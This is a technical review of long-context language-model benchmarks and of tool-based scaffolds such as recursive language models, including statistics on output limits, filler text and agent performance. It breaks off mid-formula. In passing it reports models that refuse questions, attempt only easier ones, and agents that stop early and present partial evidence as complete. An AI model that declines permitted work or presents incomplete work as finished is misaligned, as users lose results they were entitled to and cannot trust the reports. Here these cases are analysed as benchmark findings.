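Oolong, CorpusQA and SciTrek all depend heavily on counting, sorting or comparing, so a skeptic could say that they test bookkeeping rather than comprehension. Someone can understand a novel well without knowing how many times two characters meet, and a short program can add up labels without understanding them. A model might therefore fail these tests and still understand long texts well.

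Li and colleagues accept that people wouldn't naturally ask some of their questions, but argue that the questions test prerequisites, because a model that can't keep track of authors and titles is unlikely to manage a deeper analysis of the same articles. This argument is convincing for a review of 50 studies, where missing a few could change the conclusion, but less so for novels, because human readers regularly do the supposedly deeper task without being able to do the simpler one.

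Training experiments give the reply some support. After Li and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the small model Qwen3 4B on SciTrek, its LongBench v2 score rose from 35% to 45%, and it also improved on questions about financial reports. Lu and colleagues found similar transfer from their own training data. Training on counting seems to improve something that other long-text tasks use. But the effect was inconsistent: Gemma 3 4B got slightly worse on LongBench v2 after the same training.

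The workaround for the 400 complaints suggests another version of the objection, that a program could have the model label each item separately. Bertsch and colleagues point out that needle tests have the same weakness, since a program could check every sentence for the needle. They also argue that ordinary users rarely divide up their requests, and often upload a file and ask. Oolong-real partly answers this objection too, because its transcripts are hard to cut into independent pieces when a remark may depend on something said much earlier. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) compares the task to finding the cause of a software failure in a very long log.

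Testers can check how much of a benchmark is bookkeeping by running a mechanical rule on it. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) did this for 800 MemoryAgentBench questions about facts that change over the course of a text. A fixed rule that takes the latest statement solved about 640 of them, or 80%, so most of these questions are bookkeeping in a fairly strict sense. Even so, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75% overall and missed 98 of the questions that the rule solved. Of those 98, 61 were at the longest length, 262,000 tokens.

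The skeptic is right that we learn little about how well a model would understand a novel when it miscounts 3,000 quiz questions, though we should not trust it to count complaints. A high score on exact counts is more informative, because it shows that the model did not ignore most of the text. Testing interpretation still requires a test like NoCha.

### Comparing the tests

The table rates each test by how it is built. It gives scope as an amount or a share of the input, depending on which is stated. "Spread" means dispersion as used in the 2026 formula, and "difficulty of finding" means dispersion in the 2024 sense.

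| Test | Longest input | Scope | Spread | Difficulty of finding | Realism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oolong-synth | 4M | Exact counts: most of the input. Questions about one user: a smaller share | Near 1 | Low | Real short texts, artificially combined |
| Oolong-real | 1.3M | Totals: most of the input, since a roll could be anywhere | Near 1 | High | Natural speech, questions that interest fans |
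| CorpusQA | 10M (average 7.8M) | About 1% of the input, or roughly 9,000 tokens in the 1M set | Near 1 | Low to moderate | Real documents, questions an analyst might ask |
| SciTrek | 1M | Author questions: a small share. Reference questions: a larger one | Near 1 | Low | Real articles, some unnatural questions |
| NoCha | 336K | About half need the whole book, half a passage or less | Varies | High, often implied | Real novels, claims by readers |

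Bertsch and colleagues rate Oolong as high in both scope and dispersion because the relevant information is distributed over the whole input. They are right that it is spread out, but Goldman and colleagues used dispersion to mean how hard the information is to find. Oolong-synth is easy to search because every item is visible and nearly all of them are relevant, which makes it similar to Goldman and colleagues' own example of counting common words. Oolong-real and the whole-book part of NoCha are better candidates for tests that are high in both.

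Testers should choose a test that resembles the work the model will do. Someone who wants to analyze company filings will learn more from CorpusQA than from NoCha, while a publisher who wants plot summaries checked will learn more from NoCha. The number of items in the input is as important as the number of tokens. A score on nine long reports is a poor guide to how a model will handle 3,000 short messages, even if both inputs are the same length.

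Building a small private test is often feasible. A company with 400 customer complaints could have someone label each one by whether it reports a late delivery, which takes under two hours at 15 seconds per complaint. A program can then draw different mixes of the complaints, ask the model for the exact number of late deliveries in each, and compute the correct answers from the labels. Oolong uses the same method, but keeping the labels private avoids the risk that a model has seen them in training.

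### What is still missing

The largest gap is in tests on natural text longer than a million tokens. CorpusQA's inputs are well over that length, but they consist of separate documents, and its questions require only a little from each. Oolong-real has inputs of up to 1.3 million tokens and requires much more of the text, but its published results only go up to about 512,000 tokens. None of the five tests has questions about meaning, such as why a character changed sides, on inputs of half a million tokens or more.

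A few single books are long enough. *Recursive Sparse Attention* (2026) used nine books of at least a million tokens each, but only to measure how well a model predicts the next token, which requires no questions. For questions, it used an existing set on 58 novels of up to 746,000 tokens. That set changes character names to stop models from relying on memory, but the NoCha team found that GPT-4 Turbo could still recognize the original novels from excerpts.

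Some test builders have joined texts to make longer inputs, which has much the same effect as adding filler. *MiA-Signature* (2026) merged 50 books into 13 groups, such as the Hercule Poirot novels, but each of its 550 questions still belonged to a single book. In *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026), the collection grew from 4,755 chunks to 16,294, and the share relevant to any of the questions fell from 6.2% to 1.1%, partly because the larger version had fewer questions. A series of novels would be a much better test if the questions depended on events in several volumes.

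Tests that combine a lot of evidence with deep reasoning are also scarce. Most questions in Oolong and SciTrek take only a few dependent steps, however many items they involve. The hardest CorpusQA questions take more. One asks for the average graduation rate of the more selective universities, and then for the universities in that group that exceed the average by more than 15 points. But every step is arithmetic on figures that the documents state outright.

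Some of the material for filling these gaps already exists. The *Critical Role* campaign behind Oolong-real has 115 episodes, or about 6.3 million tokens based on the average episode length, and fans' records cover dice rolls and spells. People who have watched the whole campaign could write paired claims about the plot, as NoCha's readers did for novels. The results would need a careful check for memorization, because fans have published a lot about the show.

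## Finding out why a model fails: length, evidence or computation

GPT-5 scored 46% on Oolong's synthetic questions at 128,000 tokens, and GPT-4.1 scored 2.5% on SciTrek at a million. These scores may reflect poor use of long texts, but a model can also fail because the task needs more calculation than it can manage, because it runs out of room to write its answer, or because it couldn't do the task on a short text either.

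### How a low score can mislead

In many long-context tests, the task itself gets harder as the input gets longer. *Context Rot* (2025), a report from Chroma, which sells retrieval software, gives the example of Graphwalks, in which a model has to trace paths through a network described in the text. A longer input means a larger network, so a lower score could be due to the extra text or the extra tracing.

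Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, built six tasks that grow in the same way. In one, balls are hidden under cups, the text lists a long series of swaps, and the model has to work out where the balls end up. Missing one swap can make the answer wrong. At 512,000 tokens, leading models that had scored close to the maximum on the retrieval tasks often did no better than simple guessing strategies on three of the six. But a longer input also contains more swaps, so these scores don't show whether the models had trouble reading the long text or keeping track of the swaps.

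The other six LEAPS tasks are better evidence. For example, a model might see a chess player's past games and have to predict the player's next move in a new position. More games should make this easier, because they reveal more about the player's style. Some models improved as the input grew to a moderate length, but performance generally declined on longer inputs. That decline is hard to attribute to the task getting harder. The main weakness of this evidence is that many models barely beat guessing on some of the tasks, especially forecasting ones such as predicting share prices, so their scores there have little room to fall as the input grows.

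A missing skill can look like a failure to handle long text unless the tester checks for it. *RECON* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, gave a model the complete evidence in a structured form. Accuracy was still only 41.2% on counterfactual questions and 33.3% on questions with time constraints, so better reading alone could not have raised those scores much. Averaged over the question types, accuracy was 54.2% with the structured evidence and 14.8% with the full text. Some of that gap may arise because structuring the evidence already completes part of the reasoning.

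### The LURCH regression

Qin and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. They gave the 6,550 questions in LURCH to GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B. Each model answered every question three times, and its average score was the outcome to explain. They fitted this formula:

expected score = σ(*task* + *model* + *b*₁ · length + *b*₂ · scope + *b*₃ · dispersion + *b*₄ · depth)

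The function σ keeps the result between 0 and 1. The *task* and *model* terms are constants that account for differences in source difficulty and model ability. The other terms use the logarithm of each property, and each *b* measures how the score changes with that property when the others stay the same. Scope is the evidence's share of the input, and dispersion is how widely the evidence is spread.

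The table shows the predicted change in score when a property rises from the 25th to the 75th percentile among questions from the same task.

| Property | Change in score (points) | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope (share) | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 |
| Input length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 |
| Reasoning depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 |
| Dispersion (formula) | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 |

All four properties are associated with lower scores, but the intervals overlap too much to rank them with confidence. The effects are also small. When the task, model and length are already known, adding a question's scope, dispersion and depth reduces the prediction error by only 0.58%.

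Qin and colleagues also checked whether length does more harm when the evidence is spread out. The same increase in length lowers performance by 2.01 points when dispersion is at its 75th percentile and by 1.13 points when it is at its 25th. The 0.88-point difference is statistically significant but small, although they write in their abstract that performance falls "sharply" with length when evidence is dispersed and is relatively stable otherwise. The result for scope is almost the same, with losses of 1.64 and 0.75 points. For depth, the difference could be zero.

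Not all models follow the average pattern. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, greater scope was associated with a score 1.55 points higher (interval 0.42 to 2.68). Its scores were also slightly higher on longer inputs when the evidence was narrow or localized.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these are associations, and other differences between the questions could explain them. For example, extracted tables count in full, so a question about a large, confusing table gets a higher scope. A low score on that question could be due to the confusing layout rather than the amount of evidence.

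The regression could also understate the effects. The task constants absorb most of the contrast between a source that needs two paragraphs and one that needs figures from dozens of articles. Qin and colleagues' evidence check had removed many of the hardest questions, and the four models averaged about 85% on the rest, which left little room for accuracy to vary.

The gaps are larger between extremes. Within each task, questions in the lowest third for both scope and dispersion scored 6.5 points higher than questions in the highest third for both, and the gap stayed above 6 points whichever task was left out. Questions with both high dispersion and deep reasoning scored worst, at 8 points below average, but 62% of them came from SciTrek. Without SciTrek, the difference made by depth among high-dispersion questions fell from 6.7 points to 0.8.

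The abstract also states that questions with moderately high values on all three properties are harder than questions with an extreme value on one. Scores were 5.4 points below average on the first group and 2.8 points below on the second, but the first group has only 164 questions and the intervals overlap widely, so the evidence is only suggestive.

Since most questions in LURCH need very little of the input, the regression mostly compares small amounts of evidence with slightly larger ones. It can't show what happens when a task needs half of a long text.

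### Finding a sorted run

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, changed the text themselves instead of comparing existing questions. In their main task, the model receives about 26,000 random eight-letter strings (128,000 tokens) and has to find the only run of five neighboring strings in alphabetical order. A random list of this size would contain about 200 such runs, so the program that makes the list breaks up all but one.

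This is a needle test in which the model can recognize the needle only by comparing neighboring strings. The required evidence is five strings, or about 25 tokens, because the question states that there is exactly one sorted run. A low score is therefore not evidence that a model has trouble using a lot of information.

Jain and Velingker then added eight near-copies, each a sorted run with two of its strings swapped. They either scattered the copies through the list or clustered them around the real run. They also used real documents of up to 365,000 tokens, where the target was the longest alphabetical run of words already in the text. The table gives accuracy in percent with high reasoning effort and a limit of about 16,000 output tokens.

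| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random strings: find the run | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| With eight scattered near-copies | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| With eight clustered near-copies | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Random strings: find the longest run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Real documents: find the run | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| With eight scattered near-copies | 49 | 36 | 11 |
| With eight clustered near-copies | 93 | 68 | 56 |

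Opus's score falls from 97% to 1% when the copies are scattered, but it scores 98% when the same number of copies are clustered in a text of the same length. Length alone therefore can't explain the failure. Jain and Velingker suggest that a cluster forms a distinctive region, which the model can find and then search carefully.

That explanation fits the clustered results, which are often better than the results with no copies. On real documents, clustering raised Opus's score from 61% to 93%, so the clustered copies seem to help the model find the answer. The clustered version therefore isn't a neutral comparison for the scattered one.

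The collapse with scattered copies is harder to explain. Five strings can be ordered in 120 ways, and 10 of those are one swap away from alphabetical. About one in 12 stretches of five strings is therefore a near-copy by chance, which makes over 2,000 in a list of 26,000 strings. About 50 of these also have neighboring strings that stop the run from extending, as the planted copies do. It isn't clear why adding eight more would lower Opus's score by 96 points. The planted copies may stand out in some way that the accidental ones don't. Until someone explains the drop, the result is a poor basis for general claims about competing text.

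On real documents, the scattered copies lowered Opus's score by 12 points and didn't lower the other two models' scores. The planted copies were strings of words inserted into ordinary prose, while the real run was part of the original text, so the models could probably tell them apart by whether they made sense. If a user's documents contained several drafts of the same clause, each draft would make sense, and the models couldn't tell them apart this way.

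Asking for the longest run is closer to a test of large evidence. The lists are made in the same way and the answer is still a run of five, but the model now has to rule out a longer run anywhere else. The required evidence grows from five strings to almost the whole list, and Opus's score falls from 97% to 23%. But ruling out thousands of alternatives also takes more computation, so this comparison changes both the evidence and the computation.

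In another experiment, Jain and Velingker kept the number of tokens fixed but used shorter strings, so that 60,000 fitted into the same 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.4's score, with 128,000 tokens of output now allowed, fell from 92% to 10%. The input was the same length and the five required strings were shorter, so most of the drop probably comes from having more than twice as many strings to search. Shorter strings may also be easier or harder to compare, but the experiment doesn't test this separately.

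### Running out of output

Given the same text and question, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task with a limit of 128,000 output tokens and 62% with a limit of 16,000. The tester's choice of output limit therefore accounted for 30 points of its apparent failure. Jain and Velingker identify the output limit as the main cause of failure across all the models. The limit usually includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and copying out the list once would take eight times the 16,000-token limit.

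Some of the 35-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus on the basic task may also come from how the token limit was applied. GPT-5.4 could write up to 128,000 tokens, but any response over 16,000 was scored as wrong, and nothing in this setup encouraged shorter responses. Opus was capped at 16,000 tokens, including 12,000 for reasoning.

A larger token limit helped on some tasks more than others. GPT-5.4's scores rose into the 80s and 90s on the basic task and on both versions with clustered copies. Its score on finding the longest run rose a great deal but remained well below its score on the basic task. Its score barely improved with scattered copies. When Jain and Velingker gave Opus 64,000 tokens on five questions where it had run out, it ran out again on some and refused to answer others after writing 50,000 to 60,000 tokens.

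Yen and colleagues tested output limits from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens on LEAPS. Some scores rose between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, then leveled off. In one case, a Qwen model listed swaps in the cup game until it reached the limit. Retrieval scores hardly changed, so a limit that barely affects a needle test can still distort results on a more demanding one.

Models differ greatly in how often they run out of budget. In *CogniLoad* (2025), a reasoning benchmark with adjustable length, Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded its budget on 268 of 350 puzzles at an extreme length setting, while GPT-5 did so on only 32. On Oolong's synthetic questions at 256,000 tokens, Bertsch and colleagues got no answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64% of cases and none from Gemini 3 Pro in 45%. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out in only 11.8% of cases, and its score rose slightly. Without the count of missing answers, the higher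 score would look like better reading of longer inputs.

Refusals cause a similar problem. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the Oolong questions and got 44.5% of those right, for about 37% overall. The newer GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, for about 17% overall. GPT-5.2's lower overall score may not mean it is worse at aggregation, and its higher accuracy may be due to attempting mostly the easier questions. Testers should report the share attempted as well as the score.

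A sensible way to set the output limit is to raise it until the scores stop changing. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens corrected 197 of 512 answers and made none wrong. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 corrected none of 1,319 answers and made one wrong. Average use rose by only 2.9 tokens, so a limit higher than the model needs can add very few tokens. On dense long texts, scores may still be changing when the limit reaches the model's maximum. The result then depends on the model's output capacity as well as its reading.

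### Whether length alone does harm

Du, Tian and colleagues tested whether the surrounding text still matters when the evidence is short, the model has found it and there is plenty of room for the answer (*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, 2025). They took short problems in math, coding and general knowledge, put the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens between them. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word.

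Du and colleagues added filler to 1,000 multiple-choice problems. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of the problems perfectly, about as many as without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space, and even when the researchers hid the filler from the model while keeping the distance between evidence and question. They concluded that length by itself reduces accuracy.

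Some of the results are less clear. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, Claude 3.5's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 14.6% on four-option multiple-choice questions. Guessing would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a usable answer. GPT-4o lost only one point on the same questions, and Gemini gained six on the math problems.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) challenged the hidden-filler experiment. On a simple retrieval task with 32,000 tokens, a small Qwen model scored 52% when the filler was hidden and 96–99% when the same filler was visible. Hiding text leaves a gap in the position numbering that does not occur in training, so the harm from hidden filler is poor evidence about ordinary long inputs.

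The visible filler in Liu's test was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. On multiple-choice questions with 4,096 tokens, this filler lowered the same model's score from 59.1% to 57.5%, while blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Blank space is evidently not neutral, and length may harm reasoning more than retrieval.

Liu's other main result is weaker than the title suggests. The target was a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and accuracy fell to 11–21% when similar statements surrounded it. But many of those statements gave a different code for the same river (about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens), and nothing marked one code as correct, so even a perfect reader would usually fail. When no statement contradicted the target, accuracy stayed at 97–100%, though Liu could check this only up to 2,048 tokens. The retrieval models were also small, with at most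 3 billion parameters.

Chroma avoided this problem by using distractors that a careful reader could rule out. One question was about the best writing advice from a college classmate, and a distractor gave the best advice from a college professor. A single distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm was greater on longer inputs. Chroma tested 18 models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that accuracy declined with length even when the needle and question stayed the same. Chroma has a commercial interest in that finding, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

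Irrelevant text can also make a model reason too little. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models the same math problems with and without unrelated text and found that they wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens with the unrelated text. Accuracy on a set of olympiad problems fell by 9% to 15%, depending on the model. When nearly every line matters, however, models often run out of room for their reasoning.

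### A design that separates the causes

Qin and colleagues suggest that future studies keep the evidence and the reasoning fixed and vary only the surrounding text. For example, a test could ask how many of 60 customer complaints about one company mention late delivery. At 150 tokens each, the complaints would make up 9,000 tokens of required evidence in every version.

| Version | What surrounds the complaints | Input (tokens) |
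| --- | --- | --- |
| Complaints only | Nothing | 9,000 |
| One block | Neutral text before and after all 60 | 100,000 |
| Spread out | The same neutral text, divided between the complaints | 100,000 |
| Among rivals | Complaints about other companies, in the same places as the neutral text | 100,000 |

The score on the complaints alone shows whether the model can do the task at all. Any drop from that score when the complaints sit in a single block of a longer text is the effect of added length. Any further drop when the complaints are spread out is the effect of dispersion, and any further drop when they are placed among rivals is the effect of competing text. If the four scores were 90%, 88%, 80% and 65%, length would account for 2 points, dispersion for 8 and competition for 15.

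The tester should number the complaints from 1 to 60 and tell the model how many there are. Otherwise the model would have to check the filler for more complaints, which would make the filler part of the required evidence. For the same reason, each rival complaint should name its company clearly.

Earlier papers have used parts of this design. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) placed the same company filing among 2,000 to 128,000 tokens of unrelated accounting and legal prose. It also varied the filing's distance from the question while keeping the total length and the filler the same, and measured how the filler alone shifted the models' judgments. *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) placed ten relevant pieces at 16 different spacings and chose the starting point at random, so that spacing would not be confused with position. *Diagnosing Evidence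 Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* combined four lengths up to 32,000 tokens with different evidence positions and different types of distractor and reasoning.

Small choices in the setup can change a test's result. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (2026), replacing similar passages with unrelated ones raised a Qwen model's accuracy by 4.5 points when passages were 50 words long, but not when they were 80 words long. A tester should therefore repeat the comparison with more than one kind of filler and passage length.

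The tester should also record how much the model writes in each version. If it reasons much less when there is filler, a second run could require it to label each numbered complaint before counting them. If the score then recovered, that would show that the model could read the complaints but hadn't done enough work on them in the first run.

Testing the effect of scope needs a different comparison, because the evidence itself has to change. With 300 complaints instead of 60, the model has more to read and more to count. The tester can measure the counting separately by giving the model only a list of 300 labels, "late" or "not late", and the judgment by asking about complaints one at a time. If the model does well on both but fails on the 300 complaints together, it has trouble using that much evidence at once. No design can fully separate a large amount of evidence from length, since 300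 complaints are a long text even with nothing around them.

Smaller effects take more questions to detect. If a change in the surrounding text changes whether the model is right on one question in ten, the tester needs about 5,000 questions to detect a difference of 0.88 points, the size of the interaction between length and dispersion in LURCH. The 100 lists that Jain and Velingker used were more than enough to detect a fall from 97% to 1%.

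## Testing models that search and split the text with tools

A model can work on a long text without reading it all at once. It can search the text, run code on it and give pieces to copies of itself, much as a program could have a model label the 400 complaints one by one. If this works well enough, the ability to use a million tokens in a single pass matters less, and so does the shortage of tests for that ability.

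Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, make the strongest case for this view. They stored long inputs as files and gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ordinary command-line tools for reading them, then tested both models on seven benchmarks, including RULER, BABILong and LongBench v2. Depending on the benchmark and settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher with the tools than when given the whole input, and Opus scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher. They estimate that using the tools cut the cost by more than three quarters. Some of Opus's gains may only reflect its 200,000-token window, since several tests have inputs of 500,000 tokens or more.

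But most of these benchmarks need little evidence. The models went through roughly the same amount of text as the documents got longer, and Belcak and colleagues themselves infer that the tasks require little information. RULER's word-counting tasks are an exception, but a short program can solve them. Unlike Oolong, none of the seven benchmarks requires a model to judge thousands of items before counting them. The results are good evidence that tools are enough for the tests most people use, as we would expect if few tests need a lot of evidence.

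### The model and the system

A scaffold, or harness, is the program around a model that controls what text the model sees, which tools it can use and how many calls it can make. A score from such a setup measures the model and scaffold together. Someone buying a product to analyze contracts mainly needs this combined score. A researcher testing whether a new training method helps a model use long inputs needs the model's own score, because a good scaffold can hide the model's weaknesses.

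Tools can also change what a test measures. Asking a model to read 30,000 words and name the ten most frequent tests whether it can keep track of a long text. If the model can write a four-line program to count them, the task tests programming instead, and the same program would work on 30 million words.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a small Qwen model on short versions of several tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. The model did well on the longer versions of Graphwalks and MRCR, where it had to reproduce the right one of several similar passages, if it could run code. Code wasn't enough on Oolong, because a model still has to read and classify each item. The best Oolong results came from a scaffold that let the code call a model on small pieces of the text.

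### Recursive language models

That scaffold comes from Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*. A recursive language model (RLM) is an ordinary model inside a program that works like this:

1. The program stores the whole text as a variable in a Python session, outside the model's context window.
2. The model receives the question and a short description of the text, such as its length, but not the text itself.
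3. The model writes code, which can print a few lines, split the text or search it for a word.
4. The code can also send any piece to a model with a question about it, and can do this in a loop over thousands of pieces. The replies go into variables.
5. The program shows the main model a shortened version of whatever the code printed, and the model writes more code.
6. The model ends the run by giving an answer or naming the variable that holds it.

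The context window fills slowly because the text and the replies stay in variables. An ordinary search tool only fetches passages, but the loop in step 4 can have a model read every piece. An RLM can therefore, in principle, handle a task that needs the whole text.

The table shows GPT-5's scores in percent and the average cost per question. In the last row, the smaller GPT-5 mini reads the pieces of text. Each BrowseComp-Plus question depends on several of 1,000 documents. In Oolong-Pairs, the task is to find every pair of users whose quiz questions meet certain conditions.

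| Method | Oolong, 131K tokens | Oolong-Pairs, 32K | BrowseComp-Plus, 6M–11M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text in one pass | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0 (too long) |
| RLM, code only | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| RLM, code and calls to a model | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |

On Oolong, code alone did worse than reading the text directly, probably because no keyword rule reliably shows what kind of answer a quiz question needs. Adding calls to a model raised the score to 56%, at three times the cost of direct reading. That gain is only about six questions out of 50, but tools also helped on the 199 Oolong questions in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, where an RLM beat reading the full text by 5 points and a coding agent beat it by 13.

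The result on Oolong-Pairs is less dramatic than it looks. Zhang and colleagues say the work in this task grows with the square of the input, because every pair matters. But in the run they describe in detail, the system labels each quiz question once, and a simple loop then forms the pairs. One of the answers they show lists 10,731 pairs, which a model without tools would have to write out itself, so GPT-5's score of almost zero may be largely due to the length of the output.

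A system that can read every piece of a text may not do so. In one run on Oolong, Qwen3-Coder had to say which of two labels was more common among 3,182 quiz questions. The published code from that run stops after 1,000 questions, but this sample was enough to get the correct answer, as in RULER's frequent-words task.

A few very expensive runs raise the average costs. The standard deviation on Oolong was $0.85, twice the average cost, and the median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct one. In a failed run on Oolong-Pairs that cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder stored a list of pairs in a variable early on, then redid the work several times and gave a wrong answer without using the list.

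An independent test was less favorable. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) used 20 Oolong questions with inputs of up to about 65,000 tokens. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% when it read the text directly and 60% as an RLM. DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 0% to 42.1%, but it scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so the gain is weak evidence of better reading. On a plain needle test, both models scored perfectly when reading directly and 10 to 15 points lower as RLMs, and DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 89.3. The samples are small, but a loss on short inputs is plausible, since the RLM in the original study consistently beat GPT-5 only on inputs longer than about 16,000 tokens.

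Small models can fail altogether in this scaffold because they have to write working code. In *DISCO*, Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 8B on the medium and long texts in LongBench v2. It scored 30.6% with the text in its window and 9.8% as an RLM. Guessing would give 25%, so as an RLM it must often have given no usable answer. It scored 35.3% in their own system, where a main model plans the work and smaller models each search one piece of about 4,000 tokens. A low score may therefore only show that the model doesn't suit the scaffold.

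### Agents limited to 8,000 tokens each

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (October 2026) takes a simpler approach. Sandlund gave a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B, only two tools, one to read a stretch of the text and one to start a copy of the model with its own task. The model has no tool for running code, and neither it nor any copy can hold more than 8,000 tokens.

Sandlund trained the model on artificial examples of how to divide the work. In counting tasks, the main agent gives each half of the text to a copy of itself, and the copies keep halving the text until each piece is short enough for one agent to read. Each agent that split its text then adds up the counts from its copies and returns the total. When order matters, as in tracing a variable, each agent reads one stretch, updates a running note and passes the note and the rest of the text to the next agent.

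| Test and system | 10K | 20K | 40K | 80K | 160K | 320K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oolong-synth: GPT-5.4, full text | 71.8 | 66.6 | 60.0 | 53.9 | 55.6 | 47.9 |
| Oolong-synth: untrained Qwen3.6, full text | 53.6 | 55.8 | 38.8 | – | – | – |
| Oolong-synth: trained agents | 60.6 | 54.0 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| RULER, ten most common words: trained agents | 100 | 94 | 74 | 58 | 24 | 18 |
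| RULER, three most frequent words: trained agents | 93 | 100 | 93 | 100 | 100 | 93 |

Sandlund claims that the agents match GPT-5.4 on Oolong once the text exceeds 40,000 tokens. They were 2 points ahead at 80,000 tokens, 9 behind at 160,000 and about level at 320,000. Over those three lengths, they averaged 49.8%, compared with 52.5% for GPT-5.4. With 30 questions at each length, the claim is reasonable but rough. The agents caught up mainly because GPT-5.4's score fell by 24 points between the shortest and longest texts, while theirs fell by 14.

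Without this training, GPT-5.4 and other models used the two tools badly, sometimes passing the original question unchanged to a copy. Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies that it used up $300 of credit on a 100-question test, and it still overcounted.

The common-words task shows how agents lose information when they pass on summaries. Suppose a common word appears 30 times in a text of 320,000 tokens, and each of the many other words appears three times. If 40 agents read 8,000 tokens each, the common word appears less than once per piece on average, so in any one piece it looks like the hundreds of other words that appear once. An agent that reports only the most frequent words in its piece will usually leave it out, and the agents that combine the reports can't recover its count. A full list of counts would avoid this, but it could be nearly as long as the piece.

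The frequent-words task doesn't have this problem, because its top three words appear far more often than the rest in every piece. An agent that could run code would solve both tasks exactly, so the drop to 18% reflects the choice of tools as well as the model.

### LOCA-bench: agents that have to find the evidence

In the tests described so far, the system has the whole text from the start. In practice, an agent often has to find its evidence by opening emails, files and databases, and everything it reads is added to its history. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) has 15 tasks of this kind. In one, the agent has to fill in a spreadsheet of final exams using a course website and emails.

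To make a task longer, a program adds courses, announcements and emails without changing the instructions. The stated length, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, is the amount of material an agent would need to read. The agent's own history can be shorter or longer. With 128,000 tokens of material, the history was 101,000 tokens for Gemini 3 Flash and 433,000 for Claude Opus 4.5. There are 75 test cases at each length, and a script checks the final spreadsheet or database. The table gives the percentage of cases completed correctly.

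| Model | 8K | 32K | 64K | 128K | 256K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |

All the models got much worse, but length is not the only possible cause. More courses mean more rows to fill in, and one wrong row fails the task. The scaffold also cut off the oldest part of the history when the history no longer fitted in the context window. This affected Claude and DeepSeek most, because they have the smallest windows of the four. All these models date from 2025.

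Zeng and colleagues describe four types of failure that were rare on short tasks:

- Failing to combine sources: an agent copied exams from the course website but ignored those in the emails.
- Forgetting instructions: an agent had to keep a file's format but wrote different column names.
- Stopping too early: an agent had to find all products that met certain criteria. It looked at the first 100 of more than 200, found none and stopped.
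- Changing facts: an agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

Models probably often stop too early, treating partial evidence as complete. The number of tool calls leveled off at about 96,000 tokens of material, even though the amount left to read kept growing.

The choice of scaffold had a large effect. With 128,000 tokens of material, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 34% of cases in the basic scaffold and 26.7% in Anthropic's agent framework, where it often started sub-agents without the tools they needed. It completed 49.3% with Anthropic's version of programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes code that uses the tools and returns only the result. Zeng and colleagues' version of the same technique raised GPT-5.2's completion rate from 38.7% to 49.3% and shortened its history from 141,000 tokens to 102,000. Code suits this work because a loop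 can go through every page of a product list.

### When splitting works

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which a system can lose accuracy when it splits a text. They write the share of the ideal score that it keeps as a product:

share kept = *task* × *merging* × *reading*

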